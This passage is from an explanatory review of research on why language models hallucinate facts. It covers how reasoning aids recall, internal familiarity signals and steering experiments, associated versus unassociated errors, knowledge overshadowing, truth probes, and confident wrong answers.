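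Part of the gain came from computation alone. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the length of the original reasoning. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on the corrected SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other test. On SimpleQA, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

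The content of the reasoning mattered more. The reasoning rarely derived the answer, but it often mentioned related facts. When the researchers extracted those facts, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off, it recovered most of the gain from reasoning. Related facts apparently make a stored answer easier to retrieve.

Their main measure counts a question as solved if any of up to 100 attempts is right, but one success among many attempts is weak evidence that a model knew an arbitrary fact. Someone guessing a birthday at random has about a 24% chance of getting the correct date at least once in 100 attempts. The researchers reduced this problem in the second test by choosing questions with many possible answers, and the problem doesn't affect the gains on single attempts.

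*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has stored from those it hasn't. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but failed to give directly. For facts they hadn't stored, the figure was 5% to 15%, and some of those answers may have been guesses or inferences. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, so reasoning can help with obscure facts if the model has learned them.

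Longer reasoning doesn't always help, though. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) varied how long 14 models reasoned about questions they had to answer from memory. For most of them, longer reasoning didn't consistently raise accuracy or reduce hallucinations, and GPT-5 mini hallucinated more. This is compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' results, because turning reasoning on may already retrieve what the model can recall, leaving little for longer reasoning to add.

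Longer reasoning can also lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise decline. Some models invented details that supported their first guess and became more confident in it. Yona and colleagues cite several other studies in which reasoning increased hallucinations or made models less likely to abstain. They attribute this to training that rewards ending reasoning with an answer.

Gekhman and colleagues found a related risk: when a model invented a fact while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. Choosing reasoning that contained only true facts improved accuracy, but the researchers checked the facts with a model that could search the web, which a model answering from memory can't do.

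## Does a model recognise the things it knows about?

A model could avoid many confabulations if it detected, before answering, that it had stored nothing about the person or thing in the question. The strongest evidence that models can do this comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The paper searched Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, for a familiarity signal, which is internal activity that separates people, places and works the model encountered in training from those it didn't.

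Their tool was the sparse autoencoder. A single number in a hidden state usually plays a part in many unrelated meanings, so it is hard to interpret by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few patterns from a large catalogue:

hidden state ≈ a₁ × pattern 1 + a₂ × pattern 2 + … + a constant

Its training penalises both the error in this sum and the number of patterns it uses, so nearly all the strengths (a₁, a₂ and so on) are zero for any one token. Researchers call these patterns features, and many correspond to something a person can recognise.

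### Sorting names by what the model can answer

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata and asked the model for facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest.

Both groups therefore consist of real entities, so the comparison is fairer than one between famous and invented names. The labels are still rough, since a model can guess a country from the city's name, or answer wrongly on the chosen facts but correctly on others. Dropping the middle group also removes many of the hardest cases.

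The researchers then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 75 points as a detector of unknown names. To find features that worked for every type of entity, they compared each feature's lowest score across the four types and chose the feature with the highest.

The best features were in the middle layers, peaking around layer 9 in Gemma 2 2B. The "known" feature responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The "unknown" feature responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelled name "Michael Joordan".

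Ferrando and colleagues tested whether such features only detect unusual strings of letters. They ran the models on ordinary web text and compared each feature's activity with the probability the model had given to the current token. The correlations were all below 0.07, so unpredictable text alone doesn't explain the features.

They also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

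| Model | "Known" feature active | "Unknown" feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The difference is in the right direction for all three models, but at least 41% of the new songs activated neither feature in Gemma 2 2B. Some of their titles may have appeared in the training data, for instance because an older song has the same name. Even so, the signal seems much less reliable here than in the hand-picked examples.

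### Changing the signal changes the answer

To test whether the model uses this signal, Ferrando and colleagues steered it by adding a feature's pattern to the hidden state while the model ran. When they amplified the "unknown" feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused almost every question about unknown entities of all four types. It also refused to answer about a well-known basketball player.

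In one example, the model was asked where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born. It had no information about him but answered "Berlin, Germany". Stronger steering shortened the answer to "Germany", and even stronger steering produced a refusal.

The push was about twice as large as the hidden state, and a push that strong could force behaviour the model would never normally produce. A second experiment is therefore more convincing. The researchers edited the model's weights so that no part of it could write the "unknown" pattern, and refusals fell sharply, so the model's ordinary refusals must depend partly on that pattern.

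Steering in the other direction had a weaker effect. The chat model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but invented details about him when the researchers amplified the "known" feature. Across all the questions, though, amplifying that feature reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been taught when to refuse, yet their features affected whether the chat model refused. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training reused a signal that pretraining had produced. This is plausible because the signal also seems to help the model predict text by controlling how it looks up facts.

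When Gemma 2 recalls a fact, its early layers combine the parts of a name at the name's last token. In later layers, certain attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) copy facts from that token to the place where the answer will appear. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promotes "NBA" and "basketball". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Amplifying the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to a name, even a known one, while amplifying the "known" feature increased it.

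The effect was less consistent in Gemma 2 9B. Its top "unknown" feature lowered attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, but the second-best feature did so in nine.

*Summing Up the Facts* found that the question still favours answers of the right type, so reducing attention to the name doesn't stop the model from answering. To avoid inventing an answer, the model also has to use the signal to refuse.

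The signal also shows up poorly in Gemma 2's answers to direct questions. The 2B model favoured "yes" when asked "Are you sure you know" a particular player or film, even for unknown ones. Steering shifted these answers only slightly in the expected direction.

Recognising an entity also doesn't guarantee that the stored facts about it are right. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a follow-up that tests languages besides English, describes shared entity features in layers 4 to 10. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering affected this wrong answer too.

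### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million interpretable features and traced which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt. They checked their explanations by suppressing features in the real model.

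In the circuit they describe, the model declines to answer factual questions by default. When it recognises a name, "known" features suppress this default and the model answers. If the name is unfamiliar, nothing suppresses the default, so the model declines.

With this arrangement, the model only has to detect familiarity, not ignorance. It can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the detail in question. Suppose a model has often read a scientist's name but has never learned the titles of her papers. When it is asked for one, the name switches off the refusal, and the model then has to produce a title it doesn't know. Lindsey and colleagues call failures of this circuit "misfires" and link them to hallucinations. Questions about the obscure opening dates of famous bridges should cause the same problem.

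It isn't clear how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their examples as "existence proofs". Their work is good evidence that such a circuit exists in one model from 2024, but it can't show what share of that model's inventions come from misfires.

### Reading familiarity before the answer begins

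Two 2026 studies of Polish models measured familiarity at the end of a question, before the model began its answer. The first, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), tested four models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The questions covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones like "Roman Lewandowicz", which resembles the name of the footballer Robert Lewandowski. For people, the prompt was "Who is…? Answer in one sentence."

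Brzezinka's main measures need no training on labelled examples. They show how widely activity spreads across the neurons, or individual units, of one layer. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, its share of the total is pᵢ = aᵢ² ÷ Σaⱼ², and the inverse participation ratio is:

IPR = Σpᵢ²

If ten neurons share the activity equally, the IPR is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1; if a thousand do, it is 0.001. The idea was that recalling a memory would concentrate activity in fewer neurons than inventing an answer would. The second measure, entropy, also captures this spread.

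The better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every model and group, and a trained probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Choosing the best result from dozens of layers inflates such figures. To measure this, Brzezinka shuffled the labels for the athletes and repeated the whole procedure thousands of times. The AUROC stayed below about 0.74 in 95% of these runs, so the choice of layer can't explain the separation.

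The obscure names show what the measures respond to. These are the results for athletes:

| Comparison | AUROC, better of the two measures |
|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 |
| Famous and obscure but real | 0.97–1.00 |
| Obscure but real and invented | 0.70–0.82 |

The second row contains only real names, so the odd look of invented names can't be the main explanation. If the measures detected only familiarity, the third row should be close to 0.5, because the models know almost nothing about either group. The form of the name probably has some influence, though the models may also have been slightly familiar with some of the obscure athletes.

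A probe trained on one group and tested on another averaged between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the model. The largest drops involved cities, whose prompts used "What is…?" instead of "Who is…?". When Brzezinka used the same wording for writers and cities, a probe trained on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly.

The Bielik models hardly ever used this information to refuse or hedge. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented ones, and found two refusals and one hedged answer. Even the smallest model separated famous from invented athletes at 0.95, but it wasn't consistently correct about any of the 42 famous ones, so recognising a name is weak evidence that a model will answer correctly.

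Asking for one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it didn't prevent them. With the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B, a newer Google model, refused in all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones, but for only 7 of the famous ones. The difference between the two families therefore more likely comes from how their developers trained them to respond.

A model with no post-training shows an even clearer gap. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model only on Classical Chinese, the written language of premodern China. The researchers gave it 92 descriptions of real historical events and 92 of invented ones, such as an emperor ordering the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire. Perplexity, which is higher for text the model predicts less well, was 2.4 times as high for the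 invented events.

Another 92 descriptions combined real people and events with fictional details. In one, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he really did, and then demonstrates the art of flying. Perplexity for this group was 4.2 times as high as for the real events. The model had evidently learned something about which people and events belong together, although flying would be surprising in almost any historical text.

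The model nevertheless used phrases of uncertainty less often for unfamiliar material (3.5% of answers) than for familiar material (8.3%). Chen and colleagues explain that officials in classical texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" out of politeness before giving a detailed answer, and that the model had learned this custom. The difference is only suggestive, since it comes from seven stages of a single training run, but the example shows how a model can write "I don't know" without being any less sure of the answer.

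### Is familiarity a matter of degree?

For *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka collected the names of 1,200 real Polish people and places, divided them evenly into ten levels by Polish Wikipedia page views, and added 240 invented names. Brzezinka trained a probe on the two extremes of familiarity, the three most popular levels and the invented names, then checked whether its score rose with popularity among all the real names.

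The score tended to rise with page views in models with a lot of Polish training. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.57 for the largest Bielik model and 0.28 to 0.36 for PLLuM, another Polish family. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3 it never exceeded 0.11, and in Qwen3 it barely rose between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters.

Two of the PLLuM models can be compared more closely with the existing models their developers trained further on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.10 in Mistral NeMo to 0.28 in its PLLuM version, and from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 to 0.36 in its PLLuM version. This is fairly good evidence that the signal reflects what a model was trained on and is more than a yes-or-no detector.

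The wider range of names also made the task harder. In the largest model of each family, the probe scored 0.86 to 0.93 at separating real from invented names, compared with nearly 1.00 for famous names in the first study. A simple classifier given only short sequences of letters from the names scored 0.79. Spelling could therefore explain much, but not all, of the probe's apparent success.

Brzezinka also steered Gemma-4-12B, using the difference between its average hidden states for famous athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" cut refusals about obscure or invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Steering equally strongly in random directions produced no refusals and mostly garbled the text. The experiment covered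 only athletes, with 42 in each group, but its results agree with what Ferrando and colleagues found in an older model.

But a model's refusals depend on more than familiarity. Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a general caution about biographies. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models gave 1,600 answers each and never refused.

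### Memorised codes and facts met only once

Page views are only a stand-in for how often a name appeared in training. *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) controlled that frequency directly by teaching a three-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,600 made-up IDs, each with its own five-digit code. The training used LoRA, as Guo and Li did.

Before this training, the model correctly refused to give codes for IDs it had never seen. Learning a set of codes also taught it to answer every question of that form, so afterwards it invented codes for unseen IDs. One version gave the code 95991 for two different unseen IDs.

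For each trained ID, the researchers stored the average hidden state just before the first digit of the answer. For each new question, they measured the distance from its hidden state to the nearest stored one. This distance was always below 32 for trained IDs and above 104 for unseen IDs, which gives an AUROC of 1.00.

The model's uncertainty about the next digit was less useful, because it was close to zero for about 13% of the invented codes. A threshold on this uncertainty that caught every invented code would also have rejected 99.5% of the correct ones, while the distance caught every invented code without rejecting any correct ones. Liang and colleagues also report perfect separation on 196 ordinary factual questions with the original model, but a score of only 0.86 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

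In the result for codes, the digits alone may have been enough to tell trained IDs from unseen ones, because the trained IDs ran from E000000 to E001599 and the paper's examples of unseen ones start at E002000. Computing the distance also requires a stored hidden state for every trained ID. Such a store is close to the lookup table that language models lack, so the result doesn't show that the model could make this check by itself.

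The conditions were also very favourable to memory. Each ID appeared about 1,000 times in training, and all 1,600 codes take up only about 26,000 bits. Guo and Li predict false memories when memory is scarce, which it wasn't here.

No published study seems to have measured the familiarity signal for names that appeared exactly once in a model's training data. Kalai and colleagues call these singletons, and they are the hardest case because a single mention may leave only a faint trace. Even the rarer people in Zucchet and colleagues' "celebrity" experiment appeared roughly 11 times.

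Researchers could test this by training a model on biographies of invented people. The names would all come from the same random generator, so a name's spelling wouldn't indicate whether it was in the training text. Some people would never appear in that text, and others would appear once, twice, ten times or a thousand times. The researchers would also have to vary how often the text gives each person's birthday, independently of how often it names the person. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the signal reflects familiarity with the name or knowledge of the birthday.

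A model's familiarity with a name may not match what it knows about the person. If a name becomes familiar through a thousand mentions that never include a birthday, and this switches off the refusal, the model will invent a date. If one mention stores the birthday but doesn't make the name familiar, the model will decline a question it could have answered.

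## Which wrong answers look like knowledge inside the model?

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of error. An associated error draws on what the model has learned about the subject. In the paper's example, a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, probably because many texts mention the two together, although he was born in Honolulu. An unassociated error hardly depends on the subject. The paper's example is a model saying that an obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, where it has probably stored nothing about her and produced a plausible city.

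They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true. If that is right, a probe should catch "Portland" and miss "Chicago". Such errors are easy to make. The paper itself gives "Obama studied in Chicago" as the correct counterpart of the false birthplace, but Obama taught law there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

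### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the name

The researchers turned facts about people from Wikidata into unfinished sentences, such as "The name of the father of … is". They asked only about fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, because a model can often guess a fact like citizenship from a name. Two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, completed the same 12,293 sentences.

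To sort the wrong answers, the researchers ran each prompt again and blocked attention from the subject's name, so the model could no longer use the name to predict the answer. They measured the change in the model's predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P and Q are the next-token probabilities in the normal run and the blocked run, M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the same divergence as in Guo and Li's theorem. The result is 0 if blocking the name doesn't change the probabilities and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if the two runs assign probability to entirely different tokens.

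If "Portland" stays about as likely without "Brenda Johnston", the name had little effect on the answer. Cheang and colleagues set the cutoff at the average divergence for correct answers. They counted wrong answers above it as associated and the rest as unassociated.

| Type of answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated error | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 7,655 |

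By this measure, 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated.

### How associated errors resemble recall

Cheang and colleagues disrupted the steps of recall in turn, from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. The layers and positions that mattered for correct answers also mattered for associated errors. The same disruptions had much less effect on unassociated errors.

They also compared the hidden states at the end of the prompt using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. In Llama's early layers, the similarity within each group was about 0.9, since the prompts share most of their wording. By layer 25 it had dropped to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, because each name had added different information. Among unassociated errors it was still about 0.5.

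Unassociated errors form a cluster that a probe can find, while associated errors are scattered among the correct answers. The silhouette score, a standard measure of separation, is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. It was 0.40 between unassociated errors and correct answers, but 0.002 between associated errors and correct answers.

The researchers then tested several ways of detecting errors. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested it on 200 new examples of each. These are the AUROC values for Llama:

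| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The best probe detected associated errors too poorly to be very useful. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers, compared with 87% and 7.5% for unassociated errors. The answer's probability did not help detect associated errors. In Mistral, its AUROC was 0.46, meaning these errors tended to have slightly higher probabilities than correct answers.

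Training the model to refuse had similar limits. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 others it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

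### Fame makes these errors more common

The researchers also divided the subjects into three groups by page views, the same stand-in for fame that Mallen and colleagues used. These are Llama's results for the two extremes:

| Subject's popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Errors are less common for famous people, but a larger share of them are associated errors, about 29% in the most famous group compared with about 1% in the least famous. If we count only correct answers and associated errors, roughly one in five is wrong in the most famous group and one in six in the least famous. The one-in-six figure is very rough because the percentages behind it are so small. Still, the comparison suggests that a model is more likely to use what it has stored about a person if the person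 is famous, but not much more likely to be right when it does.

This matters because users probably ask about famous people more often than obscure ones. The familiarity signal that Ferrando and colleagues found won't help catch wrong answers about famous people, since these people appear many times in the model's training data.

### How much of the result comes from the sorting?

Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors because blocking attention changed them a lot, so the finding that attention matters for them is expected. They acknowledge this and treat the disruptions at the subject's name and at the end of the prompt as independent evidence. The second is only partly independent, because attention supplies much of the information at the end of the prompt. When an error hardly depends on the name, the shared wording dominates the hidden state there, which probably explains much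 of the cluster.

The sorting doesn't by itself explain why probes fail on associated errors. An answer could depend heavily on a name and still leave some other sign in the hidden state that it was false. Probes trained to find such a sign detected only a weak one. Page views and agreement among repeated answers, which don't come from the hidden states, were also much better at detecting unassociated errors than associated ones.

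The cutoff is harder to defend because it is an average, so some correct answers, perhaps about half, must fall below it. An error that depended on the name as much as those answers did would still count as unassociated. The paper doesn't report results for other cutoffs, so the 16% is best read as the share of errors that depend on the name more than an average correct answer does. Many of the other errors probably fall between "Chicago" and "Portland" in how much they depend on the name.

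The study is also narrow. Both models are small by 2026 standards, neither had post-training, and the questions cover only four kinds of facts about people. Birthplace isn't one of them, so the Obama example illustrates the idea but isn't one of the results.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided the sorting problem by planting associations of known strength. They invented 20,000 people and trained GPT-2-style models on 10,000 of them. Each person's surname determined an attribute, such as their birth city, with probability ρ. Surnames gave no information about the attribute at ρ = 0, while guessing from the surname at ρ = 0.9 would be right at least 90% of the time.

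Further experiments tested whether common detection methods, including probes, could catch invented answers about people outside the training data. Some methods worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose. Models trained to say "I don't know" about such people also did so less often as ρ rose. Increasing the model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't help.

At ρ = 0.9, a confident guess will usually be right, but the name doesn't show when it is wrong. The models in this experiment had never encountered the person, so an error can resemble knowledge even when the model has learned only about the surname.

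Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models answering SimpleQA questions. They estimated the strength of an association by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When this overlap was high, the models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, were more confident and gave more consistent answers. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from planted associations, since the words in a correct answer also tend to appear near the subject, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to very small models.

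### When a common association displaces a rarer fact

Some of these errors seem to come from competition between facts. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. They call this overshadowing, because the link between North Korea and its leader is so strong that the word "singer" has too little effect.

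The paper defines overshadowing in terms of two groups of true statements that share most of their words but have different answers, where one group is more common in the training data. Overshadowing occurs when a prompt contains the words that distinguish the rarer group, but the model gives the common group's answer. For example, one task asks for a proverb that begins "Action speaks louder than" and ends in "thoughts". A model that ignores the instruction will finish with "words".

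They measured the effect as a ratio:

R = (rate of the common answer on rare prompts) ÷ (rate of the common answer on common prompts)

If a model gives the common answer to 90% of common prompts and 45% of rare ones, R is 0.5. To see what affects R, the researchers trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens in which the common statements outnumbered the rare ones by between 2 to 1 and 100 to 1. R followed the formula:

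R = α × log(P ÷ P₀)

P is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones, and α and P₀ are constants. So raising P from 5 to 10 increases R by as much as raising it from 50 to 100. R also rose when the words shared by the common and rare statements made up more of the prompt.

It also rose as models grew from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with Bojie Li's finding that larger models recall more rare facts, and artificial sequences may be a poor guide to ordinary text on this point. The experiment still shows that a model trained only on true statements can combine them into false ones.

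An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), proposes predicting these errors before the model answers by removing the condition that may have been overshadowed and comparing the model's predictions with and without it. If the predictions hardly change when "singer" is missing, the word had little influence. Zhang and colleagues used a similar comparison to give neglected words more weight, and report gains of 13% to 28% on three tests.

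The same idea might help with Obama's birthplace. Cheang and colleagues blocked the name, but both "Chicago" and "Honolulu" depend on it. Removing "was born in" would probably make "Honolulu" much less likely but leave "Chicago" likely. But this check would also flag many correct answers, such as "basketball" for a basketball player's sport, and it requires another run with a different prompt.

### The search for a general signal of truth

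Earlier research had suggested that hidden states do contain information about whether a statement is true. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, then tested each probe on a topic it had not been trained on. The best probe for Llama 2 7B was right about 83% of the time, compared with about 54% for prompting a model with examples and asking it whether the statements were true.

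Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and then made the test more realistic. Many of the original falsehoods were absurd, such as a zebra that flies or hydrogen with an atomic number of 34. The researchers replaced these with falsehoods to which the model assigned about the same probability as the truth, and the best average accuracy for Llama fell to 77%.

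The probes did much worse on answers that the models had written themselves. The researchers collected ten answers to each trivia question and kept only the questions that a model got right about half the time. The probes' average accuracy on these answers was between 55% and 60%, not far above chance. Familiarity with the subject doesn't help the probes here, because each question has both right and wrong answers. This makes it a good test of a truth signal, but a harder one than most users' questions would be.

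The probes may also have used the wrong part of the text. Servedio and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token, but Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal is strongest at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut's capital. For the chat version of Mistral 7B, a probe on trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the last token.

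Even these probes didn't generalise well. Orgad and colleagues trained each probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most probes did better than chance, but they rarely did better than a score based only on the model's output probabilities. They did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that models have separate signals of truthfulness for different kinds of task.

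They also asked each trivia question 30 times and tested whether probes could identify different patterns of answers. When a model gave more than ten different answers, the probes recognised this with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. When it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. These probes separated one pattern from all the others, not wrong answers from right ones, so the results aren't directly comparable with Cheang and colleagues'. In both studies, though, stable errors were harder to detect than other errors.

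Later research disagrees about how general a truth signal can be. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that some early-layer probes classified simple statements almost perfectly but got nearly all the negated versions wrong. Middle-layer probes handled both. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes probes for Llama 3.3 70B that transferred well among five types of truth. A probe trained on sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those types. Training on every type at once worked well on all of them, so there may be a broad signal that narrow training data fails to isolate.

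*H-Neurons* (2025) reports a small set of neurons whose activity distinguishes wrong answers from right ones on familiar facts, new subject areas and made-up subjects. This is some evidence against Cheang and colleagues' view, but the neurons could perform well on all three groups and still miss associated errors.

Some of the high scores reported for detection methods come from faulty tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods on six datasets, using models with up to 72 billion parameters. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained the correct answer. On one of these four, a simple comparison of the wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model.

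On a dataset without this flaw, Azaria and Mitchell's probe still reached about 0.91, while methods that don't train on labelled errors scored close to chance. On another dataset, which tests whether answers are faithful to supplied passages, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Supervised probes therefore detect a real signal on some kinds of data, so we can't say that hidden states contain no information about errors.

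### Does a model have a signal for each fact?

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a signal of whether a model knows a particular fact, not just whether it is familiar with the subject. Their questions covered 3,669 football players, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of these, Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one fact and failed to recall at least one other.

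Probes trained on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the answer began, predicted whether the model would recall the fact with an average AUROC of 0.90 for both the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. In the Pythia family, the AUROC was close to chance for the 70-million-parameter model and about 0.85 for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding other statements about the same subject to the prompt reduced the AUROC for Gemma 2 2B to 0.77.

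These results seem to conflict with Cheang and colleagues', but "recall" is defined loosely here. A fact counted as known if most of the tokens in the right answer were among the model's 500 most likely tokens. It counted as forgotten if most were in the least likely 30% of the vocabulary. The researchers excluded the cases in between.

A model that answers "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace may well have "Honolulu" among its top 500. The fact would then count as known, and a probe that classified it as known would not help a reader see that "Chicago" is wrong. The type of question may also have helped the probes, since the digits of a release year should be among the likely tokens for any film. A stricter test would use only questions of one type about subjects the model knows well, and label each question by whether the model answered it correctly.

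High average scores are possible even if a detector does badly on associated errors, because most errors are of the other kind. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, and 16% of errors are associated, as they were for Llama. Its overall AUROC is:

0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.89

For the most famous people, where 29% of errors are associated, it would still be about 0.86. These figures are optimistic because they combine the best results of two separately trained probes. When Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on both kinds of error, performance on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. They recommend reporting results for the two kinds separately, which seems sensible.

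### Confident errors

An error can also pass as knowledge because the model assigns it a high probability. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied confident errors on questions that a model could answer correctly. They asked each question directly and kept those the model got right in all six attempts. They then asked these questions in another setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers.

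The researchers measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and how much repeated answers varied in meaning. For each measure, they chose the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold.

Instruction-tuned models often gave wrong answers with higher confidence. About 20% of the errors from the base version of Mistral had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of those from the instruction-tuned version had a probability of 0.9 or more. Confidence in wrong answers didn't fall with model size either. It was similar or slightly higher in Gemma 2 27B compared with the 9B version.

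Many of the same questions produced confident errors in both settings, so these errors weren't just noise. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, the overlap was 27%, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen errors. One of the settings may have encouraged mistakes, though. It describes two students, Alice, who is smarter, and Bob, who has to answer but only needs to pass. A model might therefore be imitating a weak student. The other setting, a child's request, gives it less reason to do so.

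The same group later found in *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) that confident errors made up 9% to 43% of errors on facts the models knew. They also proposed a probe specifically for these errors, but it handled them only 1% to 5% better than existing general methods.

Both studies leave out errors in which the model is confident in a wrong answer and can't give the right one when asked directly. For example, if a model always gave Chicago as Obama's birthplace, asking it again in a different setting wouldn't expose the mistake.

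## Can a model hold the right answer and still give a wrong one?

Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt also asked for factual and precise answers. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) uses such cases to separate errors of ignorance, where the model hasn't stored the answer, from errors the model makes despite knowing the answer.

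### Ignorance and error need different remedies

The researchers sorted trivia questions for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same six-attempt check as in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly all six times and as unknown if it never did, and they left out the cases in between. Then they asked the known questions again in other settings. In the mildest setting, the prompt only added a request for factual answers, and the models got 4% to 12% of the known questions wrong. In the harshest, three wrong answers came before the question, such as helium for the element with the symbol H, and the models got 11% to 24% wrong.

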